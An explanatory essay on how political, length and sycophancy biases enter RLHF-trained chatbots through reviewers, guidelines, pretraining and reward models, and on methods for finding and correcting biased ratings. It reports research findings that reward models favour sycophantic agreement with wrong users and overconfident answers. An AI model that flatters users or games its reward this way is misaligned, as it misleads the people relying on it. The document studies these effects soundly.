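Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that following the guidelines creates political bias on a large scale. Under harmlessness rules, reviewers reject hate speech, harassment and exclusionary content, which reflects the concern for harm and fairness that liberals emphasise. Conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, but developers don't give reviewers similar instructions to honour these. Under honesty rules, reviewers favour expert consensus on topics like climate change and vaccines, which the far right rejects more often. If this is correct, reviewers who follow the guidelines make a chatbot lean left, and careless reviewers would, if anything, reduce that lean.

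Hagendorff concludes that the lean is inevitable and that researchers should not treat it as a defect. Given the argument, some lean is likely on topics the rules cover, but "inevitable" is too strong, because neither harm avoidance nor factual accuracy settles how high the top rate of income tax should be. Guidelines can also contain rules that counter the lean, like OpenAI's rule about arguments for fossil fuels. Anthropic trains its Claude models on written character traits, one of which is to give people information without suggesting that they change their mindset.

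### Leanings from pre-training

A bias from pre-training carries over into the fine-tuned model unless the reward counteracts it. The bias can also affect the reward, because the reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" On positive prompts like this one, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual goals, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring answers included, on average, five words about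 relationships and none about individual goals, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based models. Christian and colleagues found the same difference between Llama and Gemma themselves, including the versions that had only been pre-trained.

Different preference data could have caused some of the difference between the ten reward models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model and used the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With another dataset, about 100,000 preferences removed most of the gap. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 preferences. Since the preference data was identical, reviewers cannot have caused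 these gaps.

One-word answers may exaggerate the effect. Reviewers seldom have to choose between "love" and "freedom", so their ratings may barely affect the scores of those words, while affecting the scores of ordinary answers more. The experiment also doesn't show which reward model is closer to what the reviewers wanted, only that the models differ. Even so, strong optimisation can amplify small inherited differences.

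### Reward models that learn the wrong lesson

A reward model can pick up a bias from ratings that are all correct. Suppose reviewers always choose the more accurate answer, and accurate answers usually sound more confident. The reward model can then predict the labels better by rewarding confidence, but it will also reward confident answers that are wrong.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for such habits: four at or near the top of a standard ranking, and an older one that used the DeBERTa language model. All five penalised expressions of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, every model scored the one without the hedge higher.

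Length affected the models in different ways. Fein and colleagues took correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and used a language model to lengthen them to 477 words while keeping them correct. The older model was more likely to choose the correct answer over a wrong one when the correct answer was long. Several newer models were less likely to, and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the usual bias toward long answers from the ratings, and apparently overcorrected, which created a bias toward short ones.

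To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that each reward model answered correctly without help, then added a suggestion from the user. The table shows how often each model preferred the answer that agreed with the user.

| Reward model | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
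| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The first column should be 0%. The three Skywork models share a training method but started from different language models, and their rates range from 24% to 43%. The comparison is rough because each model was tested on a somewhat different set of questions, but it suggests that the ratings alone do not determine how sycophantic a reward model becomes.

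Fein and colleagues also found two less well-known biases. The order of the options changed the models' accuracy by 2 to 28%. The scores also correlated with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing. This correlation averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, so a reward model may favour a familiar style over a better answer.

These measurements come mostly from questions with a known answer, where preferring a wrong answer is clearly an error. They do not measure how much of each bias was already in the ratings. For example, reviewers may also dislike hedging, in which case the reward model has learned their preference correctly.

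### Where political bias comes from

Early evidence suggested that political bias came from fine-tuning. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) used opinion surveys to compare language models with groups of Americans. Models tuned on human feedback matched the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people more closely than did base models, which have only been pre-trained. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes 11 political tests of 24 chat models and five base models, and Hagendorff cites it as evidence that the political lean arises after pre-training.

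Comparisons between base and fine-tuned models have two weaknesses. Fine-tuning uses example answers written by people as well as reviewers' ratings, so a difference between the two models is not necessarily due to the reviewers. Base models are also poor at following instructions, so one that seems neutral on a questionnaire may not be answering the questions.

Fine-tuning also leaves many of a model's answers unchanged. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model before and after RLHF, and found that 40% of the answers to political questions were the same. Where they differed, the tuned model tended to exaggerate Republican positions more. However, the test measured the model's stereotypes about the parties, not which side it favoured.

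Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, provide newer evidence of bias from fine-tuning, in this case on international politics. They gave seven pairs of base and chat models short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. To rule out a habit of picking the first option, they swapped the countries' roles and also asked the opposite question. Six of the seven developers' models shifted in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country or region. The largest shift was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose log-odds of siding with China rose from −0.15, close to neutral, to 2.91, or about 18 to 1.

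The title overstates what the experiment can show about humans. Bladon and Bent could not separate the effects of example answers, ratings and safety training, or tell a deliberate policy from a side effect. The people who write the guidelines may share their country's view of the world, just as reviewers may. Six matches out of seven is also weak evidence, since a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight. When Qwen explained its reasoning before answering, its log-odds for China fell to 0.84 and its choices split almost evenly.

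Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found signs that political bias originates earlier in training. They used language models to classify samples of the training data for three openly documented models. Left-leaning texts outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, with ratios between 1.7 to 1 and 2.6 to 1 in the pre-training data. For one model, OLMo 3, they could also examine the later stages, where the ratio was 6.3 to 1 in the example answers and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data, although political texts were rarer there.

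Ceron and colleagues then asked the models about 239 policy statements from European voting guides, in many different wordings. On the eight policy issues they studied, the base version of OLMo 3 already leaned in the same direction as the finished model, though less consistently. Its positions correlated with those in its pre-training data at about 0.9. This correlation is weaker evidence that the lean came from pre-training than it seems, because all the datasets lean the same way on these issues and the model's positions would correlate with any of them. The base model's lean is better evidence, since it existed before any fine-tuning. These results don't contradict Bladon and Bent, who studied different questions, but they make it unlikely that all political bias has a single origin.

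Reward models also have a political lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues compiled 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics for *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. One would expect this result if reviewers leaned left.

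But Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models on pairs of true and false statements about science, well-known entities and everyday facts, without any ratings of chatbot answers. They removed the few items with political content. In 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the reward model still gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average than right-leaning ones. Reviewers' political opinions can hardly explain this. The difference was large for statements about labour unions and reversed for those about taxes and the death penalty.

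Hagendorff suggests that truthful models lean left because they accept the scientific consensus on subjects like climate change. This does not fit well with the models' left lean on labour unions, or with the fact that the researchers had removed political items, including those on climate change, from the training data. Differences in wording between true and false statements might explain the result for one of the four datasets, but Fulay and colleagues found little sign of this in the other three. Alternatively, the language model may have already learned to associate factual writing with left-leaning views. Fulay and colleagues started from the Pythia models, and Ceron and colleagues counted 2.6 left-leaning texts for every right-leaning one in Pythia's pre-training data. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly.

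Recent models from different companies tend to lean liberal. In topic areas that people discuss with chatbots, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) classified 80.8% of answers from OpenAI's GPT models as neutral, 12.8% as liberal and 6.5% as conservative. This liberal surplus of 6.3 percentage points was the smallest in the comparison, and the others ranged from 12.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 23.5 for Mistral Large 3. Careless reviewers could be the main cause only if they erred in the same direction at companies in several countries. Similar pre-training text or similar guidelines would explain the pattern more simply, though companies may also recruit similar reviewers or train on each other's outputs.

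OpenAI's own evaluation from October 2025 produced much lower figures, partly because its estimate that fewer than 0.01% of responses show political bias covers all of ChatGPT's traffic, most of which has nothing to do with politics. The evaluation also counted biased answers, and a liberal answer need not be biased, for instance if the user asked for one. OpenAI had argued in *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) that multiple-choice political tests do not resemble ordinary use. It therefore wrote about 500 open-ended prompts on 100 topics, ranging from neutral to emotionally charged, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Tests Political Bias In ChatGPT*.

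OpenAI found that its models were close to objective on neutral and slightly slanted prompts, and moderately biased on charged ones. Part of the bias was that the models amplified the user's slant, which resembles sycophancy more than a fixed party preference. Reviewers who like agreeable answers could produce this kind of bias without a political aim.

### A comparison that would isolate the reviewers

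None of these studies examined whether reviewers had broken their guidelines. A developer could measure how much that matters by having the same preference pairs rated again under enforced guidelines, then repeating the training with the same starting model, prompts, $\beta$ and other settings. Christian and colleagues instead kept the ratings fixed and changed the starting model.

A single new set of ratings would not be enough, because reviewers often contradict themselves when they see the same material twice. The developer could randomly divide the reviewers into three groups and have each group rate all the pairs again under different conditions.

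| Training run | Ratings | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original ratings | – |
| 2 | New ratings, same guidelines and supervision | Variation between one round of ratings and another |
| 3 | New ratings, same guidelines, strictly enforced | Guideline-breaking |
| 4 | New ratings, clearer guidelines, strictly enforced | Vagueness in the guidelines |

Any bias left in the fourth run would have to come from the content of the guidelines, a lean among reviewers that the clearer rules still permit, the language model, or shortcuts the reward model learned. The developer would need to repeat each run several times, since training results vary by chance. The people who enforce the guidelines would also have to reject only ratings that break a written rule. If they filled gaps in the rules with their own judgement, the third run would measure the effect of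 their opinions instead.

One way to test whether the ratings cause political bias is to rate only the political pairs again. This would be a small experiment in OLMo 3's preference data, where Ceron and colleagues classified only about 5,100 of 224,000 texts as left- or right-leaning. But it could miss part of the effect, because Fulay and colleagues produced a political lean from training data with no political content. If the new ratings reduced the bias, that would be good evidence that the ratings they replaced had contributed to it. Otherwise, the remaining ratings might still be responsible.

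### How the causes combine

Someone who blames careless reviewers can reply that none of this clears them. Vague guidelines and a slanted starting model add to reviewer error and do not exclude it. The amplification formula supports this reply. Suppose that unbiased training would leave an attribute as common as it was in the reference model. Let $\theta_{\text{break}}$ be the bonus the attribute gets from ratings that break the guidelines, $\theta_{\text{guide}}$ the bonus from ratings that follow them, and $\theta_{\text{RM}}$ the bonus that the reward model adds by itself. If the three bonuses simply add up, then

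$$\text{log-odds after training} = \text{log-odds before} + \frac{\theta_{\text{break}}+\theta_{\text{guide}}+\theta_{\text{RM}}}{\beta}$$

If a reference model uses the attribute in 60% of its answers, $\beta=0.5$, and the bonuses are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, the fine-tuned model uses it in 90% of its answers. If the reviewers had followed the guidelines, the figure would be 83%. If guideline-breaking were the only source of bias in the ratings or the reward model, it would be 73%.

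Guideline-breaking therefore adds 7 percentage points when the other causes are present and 13 when they are absent, so no single figure gives the share of a chatbot's bias that the reviewers caused. In this example, a developer who enforced the guidelines would reduce the bias, but the chatbot would still favour the attribute more than four times out of five.

The bonuses can also have opposite signs. Reviewers who ignore a slanted rule may be offsetting its effect, as a reviewer who approved of the CPR instructions would have done. Enforcing the guidelines would then make the chatbot more biased.

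## Finding the ratings that carry a bias

A developer has to find the ratings behind a bias among tens or hundreds of thousands of others before correcting or discarding them. The simplest checks use a few repeated or planted questions, and they mostly catch carelessness. To find a bias that reviewers share, a developer also needs evidence from outside the ratings about which answers are better.

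### Asking the same reviewer twice

Liu and colleagues propose showing each reviewer some pairs twice and counting how often the two labels match. Let $\eta$ be the fraction of pairs that a reviewer judges carefully instead of guessing. Even a careful reviewer gives a different answer the second time with probability $\delta/2$. The two labels then match with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{\eta\,(1-\delta)}{2}$$

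If $\delta = 0.1$, a reviewer who is always careful matches 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs matches 86% of the time. With 100 repeated pairs and a pass mark of 92 matches, the check gives the wrong result for either reviewer about 5 or 6% of the time.

The usual alternative is to have an expert recheck a sample of each reviewer's ratings, which works poorly when the answers are close in quality. Suppose careful reviewers and experts both prefer answer A 70% of the time. A careful reviewer agrees with the expert on 58% of pairs and one who guesses agrees on 50%, so it takes many pairs to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues estimated that on three of four public datasets, even an ideal expert would have to check 100 to 500 pairs per reviewer. A company that could pay for this every week might do better to have the experts label the data themselves.

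Repeating pairs is cheaper, but it depends on careful people being consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people often score near-identical exchanges differently, which suggests that $\delta$ may be large when the answers are similar in quality. Like measuring agreement between reviewers, the check also misses bias that reviewers share.

Liu and colleagues compared two ways of paying reviewers, a fixed bonus for passing the check and pay that rises steadily with the match rate. Both fall short of what a company could achieve if it could observe carefulness directly. In their theory, going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its original size under proportional pay, but only to about 44% under a bonus, because extra care earns reviewers little once they are safely above the pass mark. Both schemes would also reward someone who always picks the longer answer,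 since that person's labels always match.

### Questions with known answers

A developer can also plant pairs whose right answer it already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested two kinds on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Some contained an explicit instruction, as attention checks in surveys often do, and others were realistic preference pairs. The realistic pairs identified good reviewers better, probably because people can spot an instruction and concentrate only on that item.

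The paper's method picks realistic test pairs in which one answer is almost certainly better. Such pairs expose inattention, but a moderate bias changes few votes when one answer is much better. In the earlier example, an answer with a lead of 3 got 88% of the votes despite a bias of strength 1 against it.

Planted pairs can expose a bias only if the response with the suspected attribute breaks a specific rule in the guidelines. For example, a developer could plant two equally good arguments for fossil fuels, one of which adds a warning about climate change. Under OpenAI's rule, the argument without the warning is right. If most of the team chooses the one with the warning, the developer has found a shared bias without comparing reviewers with each other.

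### Estimating each reviewer's reliability

If several reviewers label the same pairs, a developer can estimate how reliable each reviewer is without knowing any of the right answers. The standard tool is the Dawid–Skene model (1979), which alternates between two steps. One step uses the reviewers' estimated accuracies to calculate the probability that each answer is right. The other re-estimates each reviewer's accuracy as the average probability that their labels were right. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas for both steps.

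Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal label the same 100 pairs. They all agree on 50. On the rest, Ann is outvoted 10 times, Ben 10 times and Cal 30 times. Treating the majority as right gives starting accuracies of 90%, 90% and 70%. If Ann and Ben choose answer A and Cal chooses B, the odds that A is right are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx 35$$

which is a probability of 97%. If instead Ben and Cal choose A and Ann chooses B, the odds for A are only 2.3, or 70%, because Cal's vote counts for less. With these probabilities in place of simple majorities, Cal's estimated accuracy drops to 65%. After more rounds, it settles at 63%, with Ann and Ben at 89%.

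This calculation doesn't use the guidelines. If Ann and Ben both like long answers and only Cal follows a rule against padding, the votes could be exactly the same, and the model would still rate Cal as the least reliable. Accuracies of 11% for Ann and Ben and 37% for Cal would fit the votes equally well. The model avoids that solution only because it starts from the assumption that the majority is right.

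The full model gives each reviewer a separate error rate for each possible right answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies it to preference pairs, where the right answer may also be a tie. It keeps the most probable label for each pair and drops the pairs it estimates to be ties. The basic model has no term for how hard a pair is, so a reviewer who is assigned the hardest pairs may look careless. An extension called GLAD adds one. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates the answers' scores and the reviewers' reliability together.

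Adding an AI judge to the panel may not break the deadlock. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) notes that people and AI judges share several biases, so they can agree and both be wrong. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's website for comparing chatbots, adds that many biases in preference data come from ordinary human tendencies rather than labelling mistakes. Such biases are hard to eliminate while collecting ratings.

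### Disagreement with a group of reward models

Many datasets have only one label per pair, so there are no votes to compare. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared the labels with reward models' scores instead. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, each in a different random order, and averaged how much higher the models scored the answer labelled as better. For about a quarter of the pairs, this average was negative, so the models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though they had been trained on that label.

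Wang and colleagues then sorted the pairs by this average and trained new reward models on separate slices of the data. Models trained on the lowest 20% did worse than guessing on validation pairs, and those trained on the next 20% did about as well as guessing. The remaining slices were useful for training. Flipping the labels in the lowest 20% made those pairs useful too.

They also compared the labels with GPT-4's judgement on validation pairs. The two matched on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average lead, 54.4% of pairs near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. In pairs near zero, often neither answer is better. For example, when a user wanted help with an outdoor running routine, both answers only asked what kind of routine the user had in mind.

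The method looks well suited to random errors, but it could make a shared bias worse. All ten reward models were trained on the same labels, so they all learned any bias in them. In the earlier example, answer A deserves a lead of 0.5, but reviewers lean with strength 1 towards an attribute of answer B, so only 38% of the labels favour A. The reward models would score B higher, the method would flag the correct 38% as errors, and flipping them would leave every label favouring B. Measuring agreement with GPT-4 might not reveal the mistake if GPT-4 also favours that attribute.

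### What one rating does to the reward model

Influence functions bring in outside evidence. They estimate how the reward model's performance on a chosen set of validation pairs would change if one training rating counted for slightly more. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train the reward model on all $n$ ratings.
2. For rating $i$, compute the gradient of its loss, $\nabla \ell_i$, which shows how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the fit to that rating.
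3. Multiply this by $-H^{-1}$, where the Hessian $H$ measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change in the parameters. The result is the direction in which the parameters would move if rating $i$ had more weight.
4. Multiply that movement by the gradient of the loss on the validation set, $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$.

Together, these steps give

$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

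If $I_i$ is positive, giving the rating more weight would raise the reward model's validation loss, and deleting it would lower that loss by roughly $I_i/n$.

In a simple example, a reward model has a single parameter, the bonus for length, and is trained on 100 pairs that differ only in length. Reviewers chose the longer answer 73 times, so the model learns a bonus of about 1. In the validation set, the longer answer wins half the time. Each of the 73 ratings for the longer answer has an influence of about +0.32, and each of the other 27 has about −0.85. These values show the direction of the bias, but they can't be used to separate the 23 surplus votes for the longer answer from the 50 it would have received without the bias.

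The method can find biased ratings only if someone first builds a validation set that is free of the bias. If the same biased team had labelled the validation set, the longer answer would win 73% of the time there too. The reward model would already fit that set as well as it could, so every influence would be zero.

### How well influence functions find planted bias

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Calculating $H^{-1}$ exactly is not feasible at that size, so they approximated it and compressed each rating's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 ratings, the compression took about 11 hours, and computing the influences another minute and a half.

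Each of the two experiments used 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with some labels flipped to favour either longer or more sycophantic answers. The validation sets contained pairs in which the preferred answer was the shorter or less sycophantic one. The AUC in the table is the probability that the method ranks a random flipped label as more suspicious than a random unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5.

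| | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped | 6.56% | 4.17% |
| Validation pairs | 2,629 | 171 |
| AUC of influence functions | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| AUC of the best simpler score | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Unflipped labels flagged when the method catches 80% of the flipped ones | 34% | 51% |

The simpler scores used the reward model's confidence in each label or the distance between training and validation pairs. Influence functions also caught 5.3% more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o did for length and 14.8% more for sycophancy, at the same rate of false alarms.

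This is a clear improvement, but a developer could not simply delete everything the method flags. To catch 80% of the labels flipped for length, it would flag about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and only about 14% of those had been flipped. For sycophancy, it would flag more than half the data, and only about 6% of the flagged labels had been flipped. Some of the other flagged labels may be mistakes by Anthropic's reviewers, but a developer would still need to recheck the flagged pairs.

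The most suspicious pairs are a better place to start. Min and colleagues ran the length test on the original data, with no flipped labels, and had people judge the 100 pairs that the method ranked as most harmful. The judges considered 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied, compared with 13 mislabelled in a random 100 pairs. For sycophancy, they considered 55 of the top-ranked pairs mislabelled and 33 of the random pairs. Two of the four judges had co-written the paper, but none could see the original labels.

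The validation set for length contained only pairs in which the shorter answer had won, so a rating that rightly favoured a long answer could also look harmful. It is therefore not surprising that 38 of the 100 labels were correct. When Min and colleagues used the opposite set, in which the longer answer had always won, the AUC fell to 0.202, and the method ranked the unflipped labels as more suspicious than the flipped ones.

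The test of whether the method improves the reward model has the same problem. Min and colleagues flipped the most suspicious 9.84% of labels in the length experiment and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 64.1% on validation pairs where the shorter answer was better, but fell from 44.9% to 38.1% on pairs where the longer answer was better. Weighted by the number of pairs, overall accuracy rose only from about 47% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. The retrained model may have mainly learned to prefer short answers.

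A validation set can be small. Fifty pairs gave most of the benefit in the length experiment, so a few experts could build a set in a day or two. But the pairs must resemble the training data. When they came from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC for length was only 0.620. Public benchmarks may also contain superficial features that predict the preferred answer. *UNMASK* (2026) found such features in RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. In the mathematics section, a teacherly opening predicted the preferred answer better than correctness did, and in the section on factual accuracy, Markdown headings strongly predicted it.

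Min and colleagues also tested whether the method could help train reviewers. In their simulation, an expert labelled 432 pairs, and a non-expert who gave the wrong weight to qualities such as correctness and verbosity labelled 8,218. Adjusting the non-expert's weights according to the influences raised agreement with the expert by 15.8%. Real reviewers could not change their priorities so precisely, but a developer could show them the ratings that conflicted most with the experts' and discuss the disagreements.

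### Describing in words what the ratings reward

A developer has to suspect a particular bias to build the right validation set. Newer methods can help reveal possible biases by summarising what a preference dataset rewards. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an early example, uses a language model to compress the preferences into a short list of written principles, which a developer can compare with the guidelines.

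In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each pair of answers, they subtract one list from the other and train a small network to break the difference down into 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model names each feature from examples. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

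They applied this to seven datasets. In Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often. On LMArena, a public website where visitors vote on chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points. The visitors broke no rule, but a developer who trained a model on their votes would teach it to comply with harmful requests.

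Movva and colleagues flipped the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores barely changed. This worked because the researchers could tell which side was wrong, which would be harder to judge for a preference for longer answers.

The descriptions can also mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 points less often, but this doesn't necessarily reflect hostility to environmentalism. Most of the reviewers described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The method also can't find a preference for something that never varies between the two answers. Its features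 achieved about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, so they left some of the reviewers' preferences undescribed.

One could ask reviewers for their reasons. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, showed people what a model had inferred from each choice and let them correct it. The corrections helped the model predict further choices in experiments on moral dilemmas and films. Asking for reasons may not expose a bias in chatbot ratings, however, because most participants in Wu's experiment were willing to justify a choice they had not made.

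A developer can also examine the reward model directly. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs and found six suspicious preferences, including ones for redundant detail and prestigious-sounding language. These preferences may come from the ratings or from the reward model's own shortcuts, so the developer still has to check them against the ratings.

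### What the developer needs to have logged

A developer can trace a bias to particular reviewers only if it keeps the necessary records from the start. The most important is a stable code for each reviewer. Without it, the developer can still find suspicious ratings, but can't compare reviewers or discover that a few of them produced most of those ratings. Movva and colleagues used such codes to estimate that 18% of reviewers in Community Alignment preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, although the dataset as a whole strongly favours lists.

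How and when each reviewer joined can also matter. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that reward models trained on the Community Alignment dataset did much worse on unseen ratings from people with at most a secondary education. Their English and choice of topics did not explain the gap, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. In another dataset, PRISM, the reward models relied heavily on the style of the chatbot that wrote each answer. Detailed records about people and answers in both datasets made it possible to identify these patterns.

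The developer should also record which version of the guidelines applied to each rating, because a reviewer can only have broken the rules in force at the time. This record also lets the developer compare ratings made before and after a rule was clarified. If the same reviewers' preference for an attribute drops sharply after the change, the old wording was probably part of the cause of that preference.

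A developer looking for biased ratings needs the time of each rating, because a shift in the ratings may come from a change in the prompts or the chatbot. The times also show whether a reviewer's choices shift late in a long session or after a run of disturbing prompts. The developer can't reconstruct these times from the preference pairs afterwards.

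## Correcting the ratings, the objective or the reward and training again

A developer who finds a bias in the ratings can correct the ratings, change how training uses them, adjust the reward model's scores, or stop relying on reviewers. Each requires training the model again. Which one helps depends on the kind of error, because some remedies for random error leave a bias that reviewers share in place, and others strengthen it.

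### Clearer guidelines and more ratings

Clearer guidelines can reduce both random error and shared bias, since vague rules cause both. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes how the company tries to make its rules specific. For instance, the rules explain what to do when honesty conflicts with warmth, which "be honest" alone does not settle. They also include short examples of difficult cases, such as a user who wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The right answer supplies the plan, while the wrong one dwells on the need to justify the business ethically. With this example, even a reviewer who dislikes the tobacco industry is unlikely to misread the rule.

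New guidelines change only future ratings, so reviewers have to rate the affected pairs again. Developers often collect several votes per pair and keep the majority's choice. This reduces random error but strengthens a shared bias, as the table shows for independent votes. The middle column assumes that each reviewer wrongly rates 20% of the pairs that have a clear right answer. The last column assumes that both answers are equally good and that reviewers share a bias of strength 1 towards an attribute that only one answer has.

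| Votes per pair | Wrong labels from random slips | Labels that favour the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 73% |
| 3 | 10% | 82% |
| 5 | 6% | 88% |

If the developer keeps only the majority's choice out of five votes, the bonus the reward model learns for the attribute rises from 1 point to about 1.9. Keeping all five votes as separate labels leaves it at 1. The bonus will fall only if the new votes come from people who do not share the bias, or who apply a rule that determines the choice.

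A developer who has decided that an attribute such as length should not count can also rebalance the data without finding individual mistakes. If the longer answer won 73 of 100 otherwise equal pairs, dropping 46 of those wins at random leaves 27 on each side and removes the bonus for length. But this discards nearly half of the pairs, and it would be wrong to do if the longer answers were often better.

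### Filtering out doubtful pairs

Gao and colleagues tested a common form of filtering, which keeps only the pairs where one answer is clearly better. They used the true scores to calculate how likely the better answer was to win, and dropped pairs below a threshold. An 80% threshold removed more than half of the pairs, but the trained model still improved at every noise rate they tried when the errors fell mainly on close pairs, as they did with stochastic and Gaussian noise. A 99% threshold left too little data, and the results got worse.

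Filtering did not help against labels that flipped completely at random, because clear pairs are then mislabelled as often as close ones. Stronger regularisation could not replace filtering. Gao and colleagues had no success with a larger $\beta$, and more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did considerable harm.

A developer should expect filtering to work less well than it did for Gao and colleagues, because they took their confidence values from the same reward model that defined the right answers. A developer would have to take them from a model trained on the noisy ratings. If those ratings share a bias, the filter can keep the wrong pairs. Suppose answer A is better by 1 point, but reviewers' bias towards an attribute of answer B adds 1 point to B. The biased model scores both answers equally, so the filter drops the pair. If two equally good answers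 differ only in that attribute, the model's confidence is 73%, so a filter with a 70% threshold keeps the pair.

### Losses that allow for random errors

The developer can also leave the ratings alone and change the loss. Let $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ be the ordinary DPO loss for a label that prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. Label smoothing trains on a mixture of each label and its opposite, where $\varepsilon$ is the assumed rate of random flips:

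$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)+\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$$

Smoothing keeps the model from becoming overconfident, but it does not undo the effect of the flips. They have already shrunk the gap between the answers' implied scores, and smoothing shrinks it further. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore subtract the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

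The corrected loss, averaged over random label flips at rate $\varepsilon$, equals the loss on the correct labels. The developer has to know $\varepsilon$ or, in practice, try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out data. In experiments with film reviews and Anthropic's dialogues, the corrected loss did better than both ordinary DPO and label smoothing.

The next table shows what each loss does when 20% of labels flip at random and reviewers also lean with strength 1 towards an attribute. The middle column gives the learned gap between two answers without the attribute, where attentive reviewers would choose the better one 80% of the time. The last column gives the bonus for the attribute.

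| Loss | Gap (should be 1.39) | Bonus (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Label smoothing | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Noise-corrected | 1.39 | 1.00 |

The corrected loss restores the reviewers' bias along with their good judgement. Label smoothing weakens both, much as a larger $\beta$ does. Overestimating the flip rate is worse. If the developer assumes that 20% of labels flip at random when none do, the corrected loss doubles the bonus from 1 to 2. A developer could easily make this mistake by counting all disagreement between reviewers as random error.

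### A separate error term for each pair

Both of these losses apply one error rate to the whole dataset, so they cannot tell which labels are wrong, as Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, proposed a method called R³M that gives each pair $i$ its own error term $\delta_i$. The loss for a pair is

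$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)+\delta_i\big)+\lambda\,|\delta_i|$$

A large $\delta_i$ can account for a surprising label without any change to the scores. The second term penalizes large values of $\delta_i$, so $\delta_i$ stays at zero for most pairs. R³M thus limits how strongly a single label can pull on the scores. In ordinary training, this pull equals the probability the model gives to the opposite choice. If the model scores the rejected answer 3 points higher than the preferred one, the pull is 0.95. With $\lambda=0.6$, R³M caps it at 0.6.

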